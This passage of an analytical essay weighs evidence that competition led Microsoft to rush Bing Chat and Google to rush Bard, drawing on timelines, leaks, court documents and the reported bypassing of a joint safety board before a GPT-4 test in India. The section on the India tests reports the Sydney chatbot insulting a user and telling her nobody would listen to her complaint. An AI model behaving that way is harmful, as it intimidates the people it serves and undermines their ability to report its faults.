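Selection also weakens the remark as evidence. People remember it because it was the most quotable thing Nadella said to Patel, and a busy launch gives an executive many chances to say something quotable. Suppose he had five independent chances, each with a 60% likelihood of a boast if competition had cut into safety work and a 50% likelihood if it had not. The likelihood of at least one boast would then be about 99% in the first case and 97% in the second. Learning only that he had boasted at some point would raise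 a 50% prior that competition had cut into safety work to just 50.5%.

A more specific statement could have been much stronger evidence. If Nadella had said that Microsoft released Bing Chat before finishing its tests in order to make Google dance, it would be hard to explain why the head of a careful company would say that. Even if only 10% of executives who had cut safety work would admit it, and 1% of the others would say it by mistake, the same calculation would give a 91% chance that Microsoft had cut safety work.

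## Whether competition rushed Bing Chat and hurried Google

Nadella never said that Microsoft cut its testing short to beat Google, so any evidence that it did has to come from dates, leaks and court documents.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Microsoft's chief technology officer warns Nadella that the company is years behind in AI, and Microsoft invests in OpenAI |
| Late 2020 | Microsoft starts testing a chat feature called Sydney in India |
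| Summer 2022 | Nadella sees the raw OpenAI model that Microsoft will turn into Prometheus |
| 23 November 2022 | A user in India posts Sydney's insults on a Microsoft support forum |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | News breaks of a "code red" at Google |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft launches Bing Chat, and Nadella makes the remark |
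| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, and Microsoft confirms that Bing Chat runs on it |
| 21 March 2023 | Google opens Bard to users in the United States and Britain |

Microsoft was testing a chatbot two years before ChatGPT came out, and it had OpenAI's new model months before Google announced Bard. So competition could explain why Microsoft released Bing Chat in February 2023 and in that condition, but it can't explain why the chatbot existed by then, except in the sense that Microsoft had wanted to catch up with Google for 20 years.

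### Who was in a hurry

The best evidence that Microsoft rushed Bing Chat is a warning from its partner OpenAI. In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had suggested early that year that Microsoft move more slowly. OpenAI's team warned that the chatbot would run on an unreleased version of GPT-4 that needed more training, and that reducing inaccurate or bizarre answers would take time. Microsoft went ahead anyway, and Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* called the warning "prescient".

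The Journal relied on unnamed people who spoke after it was known how Bing Chat had turned out. The story also made OpenAI look good. But the warning it describes is specific and concerns the same fault that users later found.

OpenAI was also in a hurry. According to the Journal, it gave Microsoft only a few weeks' notice that it would open ChatGPT to the public, while Microsoft was still building OpenAI's technology into Bing. Microsoft employees worried that ChatGPT would draw attention away from the new Bing, and some executives had misgivings about the timing. Others thought Bing could learn from how the public used ChatGPT, which was a reason to wait. Siegler, a technology writer, quotes a later account by Austin Carr and Dina Bass in which Microsoft teams spent months of 2022 adapting OpenAI's models for office workers. OpenAI released ChatGPT before Microsoft could ship any of those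 prototypes.

Some of the pressure on Microsoft therefore came from a company it had invested in. That pressure still counts as competition and could have made Microsoft less careful, but it has little to do with Nadella's remark about Google.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was already worried in 2019 that Microsoft was behind Google in AI. *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (Confino, 2024) describes a message he sent to Nadella and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates, which came out through the government's antitrust case against Google. Scott admitted that he had been "highly dismissive" of rivals' earlier AI work, but he became "very, very worried" when he looked into how far Microsoft trailed Google in training models. Microsoft had needed about six months to train one of its models because its infrastructure was not good enough, and Scott thought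 the company was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella copied in the chief financial officer and replied that this was "why I want us to do this". Microsoft first invested in OpenAI that year.

Scott was clearly afraid of falling behind, and race dynamics can't affect a company without that kind of fear. But Nadella responded by spending money, and Microsoft launched Bing Chat more than three years later. Much of the email is redacted, and the parts Confino quotes are about computing power and staff, not testing.

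A later email shows that Nadella was also worried about OpenAI. It became public in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft went to trial in Oakland, California. GeekWire reported that Nadella wrote it in April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI. He wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had chosen Microsoft, then a small company, to supply the operating system for its personal computer, and Microsoft gained most of the power in that market. Nadella testified that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI".

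The trial also produced a memo to Microsoft's board from January 2023, a month before the launch. It projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, though Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero. The email and the memo don't explain why Microsoft chose 7 February, but they make it easier to believe that people there minded being upstaged by ChatGPT, since the company had paid for much of OpenAI's work and wanted a successful product of its own.

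Microsoft probably released Bing Chat sooner than OpenAI thought wise, but it is much less clear that Google was the reason. Microsoft's launch schedules from autumn 2022 onwards would be the best evidence. If Microsoft brought the date forward in the weeks after ChatGPT's release on 30 November, ChatGPT was the likely cause, and if it moved the date again after hearing about Bard, that second change was likely due to Google. The original wording of OpenAI's warning would also help, because "needs more training" can be a routine caution or a plea to stop.

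### The tests in India

Microsoft had tested Sydney with the public well before the launch, mostly in India and Indonesia. Deepa Gupta, one of the users there, complained on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022. Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, reports that the chatbot turned rude after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen. Ben Schmidt of the data-mapping firm Nomic, who drew attention to the post in February 2023, said the Microsoft representative who answered it had "no idea what's going on".

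Fortune could not confirm that the replies were genuine, and Microsoft did not comment on them. A hoax seems unlikely, because Gupta posted almost eleven weeks before the launch, when few people outside the tests could have known the chatbot's code name or the peculiar way it threatened people. The AI researcher Gary Marcus suspected a hoax at first. He could hardly believe that Microsoft had known about the problem and "powered through", forcing Google to give up its own caution. Gupta's post shows that the fault was visible in November, but not that anyone who chose the launch date had read the post.

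It is uncertain which model Gupta was talking to. A Microsoft spokesperson said in February 2023 that Sydney was an old code name for a feature "based on earlier models". But Microsoft also tried GPT-4 in India in 2022. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, raised the matter in 2024, saying that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Microsoft denied this at the time.

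The company later confirmed the test. An investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz for The New Yorker, summarised in Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, found that Microsoft had bypassed a safety board it had set up with OpenAI to review AI systems before release. It also found that OpenAI had advised against the test. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI, adds that Altman did not tell OpenAI's board of directors that Microsoft had gone ahead without approval.

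The test is the closest that any known pre-launch event comes to a skipped safety step. Microsoft gave users the model without the board review that applied to it. But the timing makes competition a doubtful explanation. If the test began before ChatGPT came out, neither ChatGPT's success nor Google's code red can have caused Microsoft to bypass the board. The Bing team may have thought that a small trial did not need approval.

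The safety-review claims reported from the Musk trial are not evidence about the launch of Bing Chat. According to SarkariForms, former OpenAI director Tasha McCauley said in a deposition that Altman had wrongly claimed that OpenAI's legal department had exempted a model called GPT-4 Turbo from safety review before its launch in India. OpenAI did not announce GPT-4 Turbo until November 2023, nine months after Bing Chat, so either this was a separate incident or someone has confused it with the 2022 test. Piedmont Exedra also reports that Musk's lawyer claimed Altman released the Turbo model without a safety review, and that an expert witness said no board could accept such conduct. The witness was judging facts that the lawyer asked him to assume.

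The bypassed board resembles what Frimpong calls ethics suppression, in which reviewers remain in place but lose their influence over releases. Frimpong compared four companies and described Microsoft as the one with comparatively mature oversight. It had a Responsible AI Standard and formal reviews before the boom in generative AI, but Frimpong concluded that these did not remove the risk. The study covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Copilot, the assistant Microsoft added to its products. Frimpong coded the material alone and used only public documents, without interviews or internal records. Such evidence can show pressure on a company's reviewers, but it can't establish that somebody at Microsoft overruled them to beat a rival.

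The evidence that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval is fairly strong. Several journalists have reported this, though they may have shared some sources, and Microsoft eventually confirmed the test itself. The evidence about Microsoft's motive is weak. The safety board's minutes would show when the test began, what Microsoft told the board afterwards and whether the board approved the February launch.

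### Why Bing Chat misbehaved

A rushed product can fail for reasons unrelated to the rush. To blame haste for Sydney's behaviour, one would have to identify a step that Microsoft skipped for lack of time and that would have prevented the behaviour. Branwen proposed that the skipped step was RLHF.

After its initial training, a language model continues whatever text it receives in a plausible way, so if it is given a quarrel, it may well write more of the quarrel. Developers usually correct this in two stages. They first train the model on sample conversations, which teach it to imitate a helpful assistant. Then, in RLHF, people compare different answers from the model, and a second program learns to predict which they prefer. The developers adjust the model until that program rates its answers highly.

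The sample conversations show the model only good replies. RLHF also teaches it to avoid bad replies of its own, including some that no one would have thought to put in a sample. Branwen believed that Microsoft had done only the first stage. If so, Bing Chat would behave well in short, ordinary exchanges but badly when a user argued with it or a web search turned up something strange. He found support in Sarah Bird's presentation at the launch, where the training she described sounded to him like learning from examples, together with a filter that would catch violent language more easily than an odd or hostile manner.

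Branwen was right that the model was GPT-4, which many people doubted when he wrote. After the Journal's report, he considered the rest of his explanation confirmed too, but that goes too far. The Journal said OpenAI wanted the model to have "more training", which might have meant RLHF, a longer round of RLHF, or something else. His explanation fits the behaviour well, but a brief or badly run attempt at RLHF would also fit it.

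OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, five weeks after Microsoft launched Bing Chat, and said it had spent six months making the model safer and better at following the company's rules. If Microsoft could have used that finished version, a fairly short delay might have spared it most of the trouble.

Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, described things differently on Twitter that February. He said that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", and that the hostile behaviour was "a genuine surprise". Gupta's post contradicts the first claim, though Parakhin may never have seen it. Parakhin also said that Sydney had changed gradually, from a model that Microsoft built with the chipmaker Nvidia to OpenAI's best, so most of that year's testing may have been of models that Microsoft no longer used.

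Parakhin also said that his team had been concentrating on accuracy, security and responsible AI issues. This is a better argument against blaming haste, because if the testers were not looking for a chatbot that acted offended, another three months of the same tests might not have found one. But Microsoft had reason to look for bad behaviour. In 2016 it had withdrawn Tay, its Twitter chatbot, soon after launch because it was posting racist and sexist messages. Scott said in February 2023 that this failure had spurred the company to solve such problems.

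Nadella defended the launch in an interview with Steven Levy of Wired. It was one of many interviews he gave that year to promote Microsoft's bet on AI, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella discusses his "eureka moment" with AI* (2023). Asked about pausing AI development, he said that Microsoft had not launched Sydney with GPT-4 on the day he first saw it, because the company had to do "a lot of work to build a safety harness", as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI's GPT-4 helped Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella live a childhood dream*. He also repeated his launch-day point that alignment cannot all happen in the lab.

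The dates support his first point, since about half a year passed between when he first saw the model and the launch. "Harness" here presumably means the filters and instructions that surround a model. Microsoft could have worked hard on those while the model itself still needed training, so Nadella's defence and OpenAI's warning could both be true.

Mehdi shared Nadella's view of the lab, which *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, contrasts with keeping products there until they are safe. Scott told Roose that conversations like his "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but Microsoft had already tested outside the lab. A user in its trial in Asia reported the fault in writing, and eleven weeks later the company launched in the United States with much the same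 fault. Public testing can replace some lab work only if someone reads the complaints and has time to act on them.

Sydney is most likely explained by unfinished training, plausibly due to lack of time, but nothing public proves either. A dated record of how the two companies trained Prometheus would show whether they skipped RLHF, and the project's internal messages might show why. The complaints from India and Indonesia would show whether Gupta's was rare.

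### Whether Google danced

Google appeared to be in a hurry before Nadella made the remark to Patel. Fortune (2023) reported in the week of the launch that Google had been on a "code red" since ChatGPT threatened its hold on search. In January, the New York Times described plans for a fast-track review called the "Green Lane", meant to get AI products past Google's fairness and ethics reviewers more quickly. Google announced Bard on 6 February, with an advertisement in which the chatbot made a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope.

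Google's Green Lane matters most here, because a company that plans to shorten its ethics reviews to catch up comes close to race dynamics. But ChatGPT was what had frightened Google. The plan is good evidence of an AI race, but it provides no evidence that Nadella's words, or even Bing Chat, had anything to do with it. Faster reviews are also not always worse, since some reviews are slow because nobody gives them priority.

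Google opened Bard to the public within six weeks of 7 February. In April, Bloomberg reported that one employee who tried Bard before its release had called it "a pathological liar". It also reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance, had overruled members of her team who judged it unready. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone and that senior leaders had approved a limited experiment. If Bloomberg was right, Google released Bard over reviewers' objections while trying to catch up, which is stronger evidence of race dynamics than anything known about Microsoft's decision to launch Bing Chat.

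It is hard to say how much of Google's hurry came from Bing Chat. By March, Google faced two rivals, ChatGPT and Bing Chat. Bing Chat threatened Google's main business more directly, so it is reasonable to think that its launch added to the pressure. Nadella's remark probably added very little, because Google would have had to respond to a chatbot inside a competing search engine even without it.

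Bloomberg asked Pichai about the taunt in a May 2024 interview. He said one way to go wrong was to listen to the noise and end up "playing to someone else's dance music". He had as much reason to seem unhurried as Nadella had to seem in control, so his denial is weak evidence that Google wasn't rushing. That same month, Google began putting AI-written summaries at the top of search results for all its American users, and one of them recommended adding glue to pizza sauce. This error came fifteen months after Bing Chat launched and could have resulted from competition or from an ordinary failure of testing.

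There is strong evidence that Google sped up and moderate evidence that it also became less careful, the latter mostly from employees who opposed releasing Bard. Separating Microsoft's influence from OpenAI's would require Google's launch reviews for Bard from before and after 7 February. If Google moved the release date earlier that week, or reviewers dropped an objection, that would suggest it was reacting to Bing Chat. A plan that stayed the same from January to March would suggest it was reacting to ChatGPT.
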